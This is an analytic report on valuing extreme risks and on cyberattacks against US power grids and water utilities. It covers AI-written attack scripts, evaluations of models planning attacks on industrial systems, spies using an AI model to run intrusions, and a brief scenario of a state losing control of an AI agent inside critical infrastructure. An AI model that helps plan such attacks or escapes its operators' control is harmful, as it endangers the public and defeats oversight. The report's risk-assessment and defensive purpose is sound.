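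A simplified example shows how the theorem works. Suppose a society measures a disaster by how many times it halves people's consumption. One halving leaves 50%, two leave 25%, and ten leave about 0.1%. Suppose the harm is 1 at today's consumption and doubles with each halving. Very large losses then count for more than they did under the textbook assumption used earlier.

If the number of halvings follows a bell curve around zero with a known standard deviation of 1, extreme disasters are so unlikely that they add little to the expected harm, which is 1.27.

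But the society cannot know the standard deviation. Suppose it estimates the figure from three past events and again gets 1. The true figure could be much larger, because all three events may have been mild by luck. The standard (Bayesian) method is to average over all possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better. This turns the bell curve into Student's t distribution, which has a heavy tail.

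| Consumption halves at least | Chance if the spread is known | Chance if it is estimated from three events | Harm | Harm × chance with the estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 10 times | Less than 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 940 | 1,024 | 1.1 |
| 20 times | Practically zero | 1 in 7,300 | About 1 million | 143 |

Between 10 and 20 halvings, the chance becomes about eight times smaller while the harm becomes about a thousand times greater. The product in the last column keeps growing for larger disasters, so expected harm is infinite and expected utility, which counts harm as negative, is minus infinity. More past events would make the tail thinner, but with any finite number of them, the harm still doubles with each halving and eventually grows faster than the chance falls.

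The insurance example with a Pareto distribution also had an infinite average, but there the money losses had no limit. Here nobody can lose more than everything they have, and the average is infinite because of how bad people are assumed to find having almost nothing.

Weitzman expressed his result as the amount people should give up today to have slightly more in the future, and that amount also has no limit. Taken literally, the result implies that a society should spend nearly all it has on precautions. Expected utility also could not be used to choose among them, because it would be minus infinity for every option that left some chance of catastrophe.

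### Replies to the theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later paper on extreme events, he explained that expected loss can be infinite only with both a heavy tail and unlimited exposure.

The result also depends on how harm increases as consumption falls. In the example, harm doubled with each halving of consumption. Under the textbook assumption, harm would rise by the same amount with each halving, and expected utility would be finite despite the heavy tail.

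Another reply is that utility should have a lower bound, because even human extinction is a finite harm. People don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as people get poorer. He found that if that value is capped, a heavy tail matters much less and can even justify less spending than a thin one.

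A limit on harm removes the infinity, but expected harm may then depend on where the analyst sets the limit. In the example, expected harm is about 3.6 if harm cannot exceed 1,024, and about 190 if the limit is about a million. If the standard deviation were known, expected harm would be 1.27 in both cases. Insurance analysts face the same difficulty when they cap losses.

The example also shows how much the theorem depends on situations that could not occur. After ten halvings, a person who now lives on $16,000 a year would have about $16. Everyone would be dead long before that, so what matters is the probability of extinction and how bad we consider it, not the exact shape of the curve beyond that point. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about his basic ideas than about technicalities. The useful part of his argument is that a cost-benefit study of a catastrophe should state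 both the tail and the lower bound it assumes, and show how the answer changes with each.

### Precaution instead of averaging

Nordhaus kept expected utility and questioned Weitzman's assumptions. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject averaging for risks of ruin, in which a whole system could fail. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe, and they place the burden of proof on those who propose the action.

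An average can be misleading when a loss may be permanent. Suppose 1,000 islands each grow 5% richer every year but also have a 1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys them for good. Average wealth, with destroyed islands counted as zero, rises by about 4% a year. But only about 366 islands remain after 100 years, and about seven after 500. The average is still rising then because those seven are enormously rich, which doesn't help the people on the islands that were destroyed. Humanity has only one planet, so it is in the position of a single island, with no survivors elsewhere to offset its loss.

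The argument shows that ruin can be nearly certain even when the average outcome is good. A small yearly risk doesn't always make ruin nearly certain, though, because the risk may fall quickly enough over time for the total to stay low. The argument also doesn't rule out using expected utility, which can give ruin extra weight.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid everything. Sunstein has argued that doing nothing also carries risks, so a strict version would prohibit both acting and not acting. A ban on research into dangerous viruses, for example, would prevent some accidents and make weapons harder to develop, but might delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic. Restrictions on AI raise the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous also make it useful to people developing medical treatments, and that harmful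 and medical uses are often hard to tell apart.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this "paranoia and paralysis" by limiting the precautionary principle to certain kinds of risk. This leaves dangers that can't threaten everyone, such as a factory fire, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't help when both options carry some risk of ruin. Suppose a research ban would cut the yearly chance of an engineered catastrophe from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but raise the chance of a natural one from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The total would fall from 4 to 3 in 100,000, so the ban would be worthwhile on this measure. If the natural risk rose to 4 in 100,000 instead, the ban would do more harm than good. Policymakers can still put survival above everything else, but to do so they must estimate these probabilities, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

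The principle is more useful when a precaution imposes little burden and carries no comparable danger of its own. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA probably meet both conditions. They cause some delay and expense for legitimate laboratories, but it is hard to see how they could lead to a catastrophe.

### Expected value and future generations

Ordinary expected value, which averages over outcomes, can also justify spending a lot on extreme risks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses it to estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons would probably cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, if the lives of future people count. An earlier study of a system to deflect asteroids estimated about $2.50.

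The basic calculation is

cost per life-year = spending ÷ (chance of extinction × share of it removed × life-years at stake).

Suppose, for illustration, that $100 billion would remove 1% of the chance of extinction this century. If humanity could otherwise continue at 10 billion people for a million years, 10^16 life-years are at stake. If only people alive today count, and they have an average of 40 years left, the figure is about 3 × 10^11.

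| Chance of extinction this century | Cost per life-year, with future generations | Cost per life-year, people alive today only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.10 | $3,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $310,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | $31 million |

Every row describes the same programme, but its cost per life-year varies 10,000-fold with the guessed probability. Counting future generations lowers that cost by a further factor of about 30,000. The spending then looks like a bargain even at a probability of 1 in a million, whereas without them it is excellent value at 1 in 100 and absurdly expensive at 1 in a million.

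The choice about future lives is ethical, and better data won't settle it. The probability is a factual question, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate it. The share of the risk removed is also largely a guess, and any error in it changes the result proportionally.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that ordinary health spending probably reduces extinction risk too, and that measures against extinction also help with smaller outbreaks. They don't conclude that governments should put all their money into preventing extinction. Smallpox eradication cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives. The overlap between ordinary health spending and extinction prevention is a better basis for a budget than the extinction figures. Natural epidemics alone may justify spending on faster vaccines or disease surveillance, so the case for it doesn't depend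 on knowing whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

### When the estimate is tiny

Someone might reply that careful analysis can show the chance of a catastrophe to be so small that we can ignore it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is correct. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The overall probability is therefore

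P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 in that case, the possible flaw adds 1 in 10 million to the overall chance. The total is about 100 times the expert's figure. Making the calculation more precise would barely change it, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. To lower it much, the expert would have to find independent arguments that don't share the same possible flaw.

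Ord and colleagues tested the idea on safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on such risks. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because even excellent scientists make serious errors. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

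Even if the argument that a risk is tiny turns out to be flawed, the catastrophe may still be extremely unlikely for other reasons. Someone has to estimate how unlikely it is in that case, because critics who could simply assume a high figure could make any activity look dangerous.

Allowing for the possibility of error raises very low estimates of pandemic risk by a much larger proportion than it lowers high ones. A quarter of the forecasters in the follow-up study initially put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less. If a forecaster who says 0.005% accepts a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that the group's median of 0.3% is right, their estimate should rise to about 0.035%, seven times as high. A forecaster who says 1% and makes the same allowance should come down only to 0.93%.

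## A $100 billion attack on the US power grid

Officials fear a long blackout because water pumps, card payments, phone networks and ports soon stop working without electricity. Even so, a country can recover from a blackout far more easily than from an engineered pandemic. Two studies have estimated how large a cyberattack on the American grid might be and what it would cost.

### The Lloyd's scenario

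*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC. The attackers prepare for many months, then damage 50 generators on one summer day. Utilities restore power to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The report also includes two more severe versions of the scenario.

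| Version | Generators damaged | Average days without power | Sales lost directly | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Longer | 50 | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the standard version and $71.1 billion in the extreme one, less than a tenth of the economic loss in each case.

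The Cambridge team assumed that areas without power would export nothing, and that consumption and labour productivity there would fall by half until the power came back. The five-year totals also include slower effects on the wider economy, which make them about four times the direct losses. The totals don't include a value for the deaths the report expects from heat, accidents and failed hospital generators.

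Lloyd's presents the scenario as a stress test of whether insurers could survive a given disaster, and calls it improbable. But it judges the scenario likely enough to fall within the industry's benchmark of a 1-in-200 chance each year. No record of past attacks could support that figure. If the chance were 1 in 200, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion a year for the standard version, or $5.1 billion for the extreme one. The report puts the cost of ordinary American power cuts at about $96 billion a year, two-thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. Brief interruptions are therefore a much bigger problem than the catastrophe if expected loss is the only measure.

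The catastrophe matters more to insurers because all the claims would arrive at once. For the country it would be painful but recoverable, since even $1 trillion is only about 3% of annual output.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works out how large an attack would have to be to cause $100 billion in damage. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

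The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid provides a rough check. Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If the power was off for six hours, that comes to about 50,000 person-days (people multiplied by days). GovAI's blackout scenario comes to 700 million person-days, 14,000 times as many, because it affects 500 times as many people for 28 times as long.

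The two studies' estimates are closer than their totals suggest. In all three Lloyd's versions, the direct loss is about $173 per person per day without power, while GovAI's figures imply about $143. At the Lloyd's rate, GovAI's blackout would cost about $120 billion directly, but roughly $500 billion over five years. Anyone who sets a danger threshold in dollars therefore has to say which losses it includes.

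GovAI considered two routes to such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a chain of failures and then prevent power from being restored. GovAI found no single technical step on either route that would stop them. The main obstacle seems to be organising the many different skills needed to attack dozens to hundreds of targets. The country has three separate grids and thousands of utilities, as the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* points out, and an attacker has to learn how they fit together.

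### One success made of many

To cause a very large blackout, an intruder must complete a chain of steps at each of many sites at about the same time. The IRA's remark that it only had to be lucky once therefore doesn't fit this kind of attack.

Suppose an attacker tries 100 sites and needs at least 50 to fail together for a very large blackout, or tries ten and needs five for a smaller one. These illustrative numbers show how the difficulty changes with scale. The last column assumes that all 100 sites share one flaw, so they all fail or all hold. The other columns assume that the sites are independent.

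| Chance of success at each site | At least 1 of 100 | At least 5 of 10 | At least 50 of 100 | At least 50 of 100, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 15% | 0.002% | 30% |
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 37% | 3% | 40% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 83% | 98% | 60% |

A very large blackout requires an attacker to succeed at many sites, which protects the defender much as pooling protects an insurer. An attacker with a 30% chance of success at each site is almost certain to bring down at least one and has almost no chance of bringing down half. But if AI raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, the chance of a very large blackout would jump from 3% to 54%. A flaw shared across sites removes the protection altogether. NotPetya, for example, spread to many companies through one accounting program.

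Preparing so many attacks also makes discovery more likely. If each site has a 2% chance of noticing the intruder, an attacker has an 82% chance of staying hidden at all of ten sites, but only a 13% chance at all of 100. A discovery at one site protects the others only if the company shares it. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few power companies notice unusual traffic, mistake it for a fault and keep it to themselves, partly to protect their reputations. The Council on Foreign Relations said in an older analysis that efforts to use one company's detection to block an intruder across the whole industry were at an early stage.

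The shortage of skilled organisers that GovAI identified as an obstacle may not protect the grid for long, because AI agents make it cheaper to run many operations at once. The spies who used Claude in 2025 already ran many intrusions in parallel, although they didn't need all of them to succeed on the same day.

### Why $10 billion may be a better trigger

AI companies and governments can decide in advance to add safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous ability. GovAI concludes that the ability to enable a $100 billion attack on the grid is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to that scenario. An AI system that let people with little skill organise hundreds of attacks would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere, and those should already have given its developer reason to act.

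GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and thinks $10 billion may be a more useful threshold. At its implied rate of $143 per person per day, a blackout would have to total about 70 million person-days to cost that much. Murray and colleagues' largest grid scenario concerns a single utility with 7 to 9 million metered customers. If those customers represent about 20 million people, blacking out the whole utility for three and a half days would reach $10 billion. The attacker would still have to disrupt many sites, but they would have the same owner and probably much of the same equipment.

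The table above supports using the lower threshold as a warning. At a 30% success rate per site, a test for the larger attack would show almost no danger, although the smaller attack would already have a 15% chance of success. Losses of around $10 billion also have precedents in NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure, so analysts can compare their estimates with real losses.

However, a lower threshold doesn't justify the same spending. If AI raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%, the expected loss would rise by $200 million a year. Safeguards that prevented the whole increase would be worth about that much, plus any losses they prevented elsewhere. Restrictions that also kept useful security tools from utilities could easily cost more.

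GovAI's point about other dangers is also limited, because the $100 billion threshold is redundant only if earlier safeguards cover cyberattacks. Safeguards that a developer adds because a model could help make a biological weapon may do nothing to stop it from helping to attack a power company.

### Does fear of retaliation protect the grid?

The most capable states may already be able to cause $100 billion of damage. GovAI argues that outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation makes them less willing to do it, so it's unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond to an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace.

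The threat of retaliation may do more to limit the size of attacks than to prevent them. The state attacker in Murray and colleagues' scenario wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to provoke clear retaliation. This is another reason to watch the $10 billion range.

Several kinds of attack could also escape deterrence:

- A state already at war has less to lose. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Congress in 2025 that an attack on critical infrastructure would be part of any major conflict, as the SANS Institute reported.
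- Someone could cause an outage by accident. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state already inside a critical system might lose control of an AI agent. Lee knew of an intelligence operation that accidentally caused visible destruction at an industrial site and nearly hurt several people. It took about a month to establish that it had been an accident.
- Terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes.
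- The attacker may expect to stay hidden. In the Lloyd's scenario, investigators never identify who was responsible.

GovAI is right that AI's effect on the risk from states is unclear, but it may still be large. Nobody has good evidence for the probabilities involved. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of war with a capable state, and a 20% chance that such a war would include a $100 billion blackout. The expected loss is then $400 million a year. If AI doubled the chance of a blackout during such a war, it would add another $400 million a year.

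### Poland and the attacks of 2026

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack came during severe winter weather. But it disrupted only communications, and electricity and heat supplies continued (Paganini, 2026). In August 2026, Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, revealed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in December 2025 (CERT Polska, 2026).

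The attack supports GovAI's view of what is difficult, because a capable state reached dozens of sites at once and still caused no blackout. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reported that 500,000 people could have lost electricity if the attack had succeeded. Even a week without power for all of them would have totalled 3.5 million person-days, one two-hundredth of GovAI's blackout, and cost about $500 million at GovAI's rate.

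It is weaker evidence for deterrence, since Poland was attacked despite being a member of NATO. Britain and the European Union did not formally blame Russia's security service, the FSB, until July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). Security companies had suspected a different group, which Dragos linked to techniques used by Russian military intelligence. That disagreement would matter little for retaliation, because both attributions point to Russia, but the long delay might matter more.

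In July 2026, attackers with suspected links to Iran shut down a small British power facility for four days. Officials confirmed the attack (Jones, 2026, *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*), which had no noticeable effect on the national supply (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). A security specialist quoted by Zorz feared that the next attack might hit several small operators at once.

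An Iran-affiliated group has been targeting industrial controllers in energy and other US sectors since at least March, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). On 7 December, Geller reported in *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (2026) that the group CyberAv3ngers had begun a new campaign against the American energy sector and was becoming bolder and more destructive.

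These attacks took place during a war between Iran and the United States, so deterrence should have been weaker than usual. Yet in October, Lawson (2026) judged in *The Day After 2* that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. Iran may have held back to avoid escalation, but it seems at least as likely that it lacked the ability to do more. If it lacked the ability, AI that supplied the missing skill could make its cyberattacks more effective.

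Other intrusions had less disruptive aims or effects. In August, American authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign that had targeted power companies and the Department of Energy for years (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). In October, an intrusion at a Colorado electricity cooperative disrupted its billing and telephones (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*). A criminal group said it had stolen data and threatened more disruption. Incidents like these are common enough to budget for using expected loss, but they provide little evidence about the chance of a week-long blackout.

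### AI plans for attacks

The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that ten models made 2,520 attempts to produce complete plans, as part of nearly 17,000 tests. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective.

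Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves, succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 5% for the best American one. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the differences came from ability, safety training or something else.

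The results show that some models can do much of the planning that once required a specialist. But Frenos tested only the models' plans, not whether they could carry them out against defenders who might notice. A 90% success rate at planning also doesn't mean a model could coordinate a hundred attacks. Frenos sells security to the operators of such systems and benefits if they are alarmed, although its simple setup may have understated what the models could do with better tools.

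*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 inside simulated networks, which is closer to a real attack. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the models' computing budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model.

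In a 2017 Scientific American interview, *Is the Power Grid Getting More Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks?*, Lee recalled a joke that illustrates the gap between gaining access to a control system and causing damage. When security testers boast of all the flaws they have found in a system, the joke's answer is to give them full access and ask them to make the lights blink. AI is now narrowing this gap. Specialists quoted by Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, say that attackers used to need the actual devices or long study of the manuals, but that AI reduces the time and expertise required.

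### Do warnings about the worst case help?

In the same interview, Lee said realistic cyberattacks would cause outages lasting hours, perhaps a day, and at most a week. He thought adversaries gained more from American politicians' fear of a blackout than they would from cutting the power for six hours. Lee and Caltagirone (2017) warned that "fear will drive the wrong responses". Lee had helped review the Lloyd's scenario, so he wasn't opposed to studying extreme cases.

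Lawson objects more broadly that American officials and companies have been rehearsing cyber catastrophes since the 1990s, and that the stories often serve the interests of whoever tells them. He applies this criticism to AI companies that are preparing for "the day after" a major attack and briefing members of Congress about it. He supports contingency planning but objects to treating a frightening scenario as evidence that it will happen.

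Such scepticism is useful for a forecast by the security company Centrii. It gives a 92% chance of a major cyberattack on grid batteries within five years, equivalent to about 40% a year, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). The 92% figure is surprisingly precise for a type of attack with so little history.

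Officials' warnings have still become more urgent. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was certain, perhaps within one to five years. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that AI would help attackers disable backup systems as well as the main supply. Richard Horne, who leads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI attacks on the country's infrastructure by 2028. But his agency reported that AI is more likely to improve existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best tools on everything would waste them.

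Lee now sounds more worried. He told Congress that the country was "not prepared for a major attack", and in 2026 he said state hacking teams were probably being told that they might have to use their access within 12 months, according to longform.social. This is compatible with his earlier view, because a blackout of a few days is worth preparing for even though exaggerating it can draw money away from ordinary preparation.

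### Preventing entry or limiting the blackout

Defenders can make a blackout less likely, or they can limit how many people it affects and how long it lasts. Suppose better preparation would cut the blackout in GovAI's scenario from seven days to three and a half, saving $50 billion. That preparation is worth $250 million a year if the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 in 200, but only $25 million a year if the chance is 1 in 2,000.

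Faster recovery helps after storms and equipment failures as well as cyberattacks. On the Lloyd's figures, power cuts longer than five minutes cost about $32 billion a year. Reducing that by 1% would save about $320 million a year, whatever the chance of a cyberattack. This makes investment in faster recovery easier to justify than a measure that works only against attackers.

Transformers can take years to replace, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes, so keeping spares deals with the slowest part of recovery. Average failure rates are a poor guide to how many to keep. If 1,000 transformers each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, 20 spares will be enough in more than 99% of years, but an attack that destroyed 50 at once would leave 30 without replacements. The number of spares therefore has to come from a stress test, and someone has to decide which scenario to pay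 for. Spares also don't help against an attack that keeps the power off without breaking equipment.

Manual operation is useful in both cases. Lee said American crews were good at working without computers because they had practised during hurricanes and winter storms, and they usually restored power within hours or days. He also warned that companies were losing this ability as they automated and had fewer people to do the work. Keeping enough trained staff costs money every year, but unlike a spare transformer, they are useful in many kinds of ordinary emergencies.

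Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that dispersed generation, such as solar panels and batteries spread across many sites, can force an attacker to disrupt far more targets. This works only if the sites can fail separately. Companies increasingly control many small generators together, and a flaw in their shared software could put the grid in the last column of the table. Poland's attackers targeted this kind of equipment. The US Department of Energy is using AI to find weaknesses and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). That could help it find weaknesses that would make many sites fail together before an attacker does.

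Restoration drills could shorten a blackout by days without new equipment. In the Lloyd's scenario, some areas go without power for up to two weeks because utilities won't reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others. Companies that have practised checking their systems and sharing findings could reconnect sooner. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the government's coordination needs improvement even in smaller incidents, and recommends an operations centre and a lead agency with more authority.

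Keeping attackers out is still worthwhile, because it prevents theft, ransomware and small outages, and can be very effective against a large coordinated attack. In the earlier example, reducing the attacker's success at each site from 50% to 40% cuts the chance of a very large blackout from 54% to 3%. Strengthening the grid so that 60 sites must fail instead of 50 has the same effect. But if all the sites share a flaw, better security at each site lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%, and a stronger grid doesn't lower it at all. Restoring power quickly would still shorten the blackout.

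Prevention also has to include small utilities. In 2019 GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the threshold that decides which operators must follow all the grid security standards. Regulators had chosen it without assessing a coordinated attack on widely scattered targets, each small enough to fall below it. Judging each site by the damage its own failure would cause misses this risk.

The US government has already shifted its emphasis from prevention towards resilience, according to *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations likewise thought security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. For the grid, the first extra money should probably go to drills, trained crews and the sharing of warnings, which are useful in ordinary years too. Large stocks of spare transformers are harder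 to justify, because much of their value depends on a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate well.

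## The 2026 attacks on water utilities

In late July 2026, attackers disrupted dozens of American water utilities within a few days. Water systems are easier to disrupt one at a time because most serve a single town, whereas an attacker must disable many power stations together to cause a very large blackout. The harm from the July attacks was small and the towns recovered, so ordinary expected-loss reasoning suits them better than it does a national blackout. But a utility can calculate its own expected loss correctly and still spend too little on security, because most of the harm falls on the town it serves.

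### What happened

On a Monday morning in late July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Workers then ran the pump by hand and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

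Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota communities hit on 26 and 27 July, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026). Another, Maple Plain, briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pump station failed during the night, and officials told residents to boil their water.

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and open valves. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attackers reached these devices over the internet and changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water.) Some utilities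 lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, which is why utilities tell people to boil water when it happens.

The public counts of victims measure different things. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Attackers targeted all of these systems but didn't necessarily get into all of them. A count by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated the Georgia attack as medium severity and all the others lower. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks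 on water systems* put the number of affected states at a dozen or more.

### Who was blamed

McLaughlin reported that the US government had not officially blamed anyone by 12 August. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) stated that American intelligence agencies held Iran's Revolutionary Guard responsible for the Minnesota attacks. Security researchers suspected the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers. McLaughlin wrote that the group had not claimed responsibility, while CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* stated that it had, as a warning to the United States to back down. President Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, and the state's governor, Tim Walz, rejected the accusation.

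*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported in December that the group behind the earlier water attacks was running a new campaign against American energy companies, which extended to water utilities and to Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes.

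### Where AI was involved

The documented use of AI was in a different set of intrusions. On 19 August, five US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). It describes attackers who search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers and exploit known flaws or weak passwords to get in. They then run AI-written scripts, which can read and change a controller's data and program and which look like legitimate monitoring tools.

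The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing methods to cause disruption later. The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such scripts.

| | July attacks on water utilities | Activity in the August advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 | Siemens S7 series |
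| What the attackers did | Locked operators out; altered control programs in at least one case | Explored controllers, tested scripts, read and wrote data |
| Evidence of AI | None in the FBI and EPA notice | AI-generated scripts |
| Reported harm | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices, manual operation | None |

Sabin connected the two more closely, writing that the script's target had played a key role in the water attacks. But the FBI and EPA had seen the July behaviour only on Rockwell equipment. The same group could still be behind both, since the agencies warned in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were also targeting Siemens devices. Even if it was, that wouldn't show that AI helped in July. The attackers may not have needed it, because many of the controllers they reached still had default passwords or no protection.

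AI could matter more in the next stage of the attacks. Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, said in The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the reconnaissance was the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half would take little effort.

### What the limited harm shows

CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). Officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, published by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. CSIS gives much of the credit to operators who quickly switched to manual control and backup supplies.

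This is decent evidence that locking operators out of a small water system rarely causes a disaster, but it isn't conclusive, even for attacks of that kind. If each of 100 independent attacks had a 2% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be a 13% chance that none of them did. These attacks were also not independent, because they used the same method at about the same time.

The attacks show less about what could happen if an attacker wanted to do more damage. An operator who is locked out notices and switches to manual control, but someone who quietly altered a controller's program could do harm before anybody noticed. The FBI and EPA know of at least one organisation whose programs changed. Chris Hughes, one of two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR that talking to security experts made him think of possibilities such as a hacker bursting a pipe by varying the pressure.

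As with the attacks on energy companies, it is unclear whether the July attackers held back or did the most they could. CSIS leans towards the view that they were opportunists, using whatever access they could get quickly, mainly to frighten the public. It also argues that Iran's leaders may not have ordered the attacks. If either point is right, the limited harm in July is a poor guide to what a better-prepared attacker would achieve.

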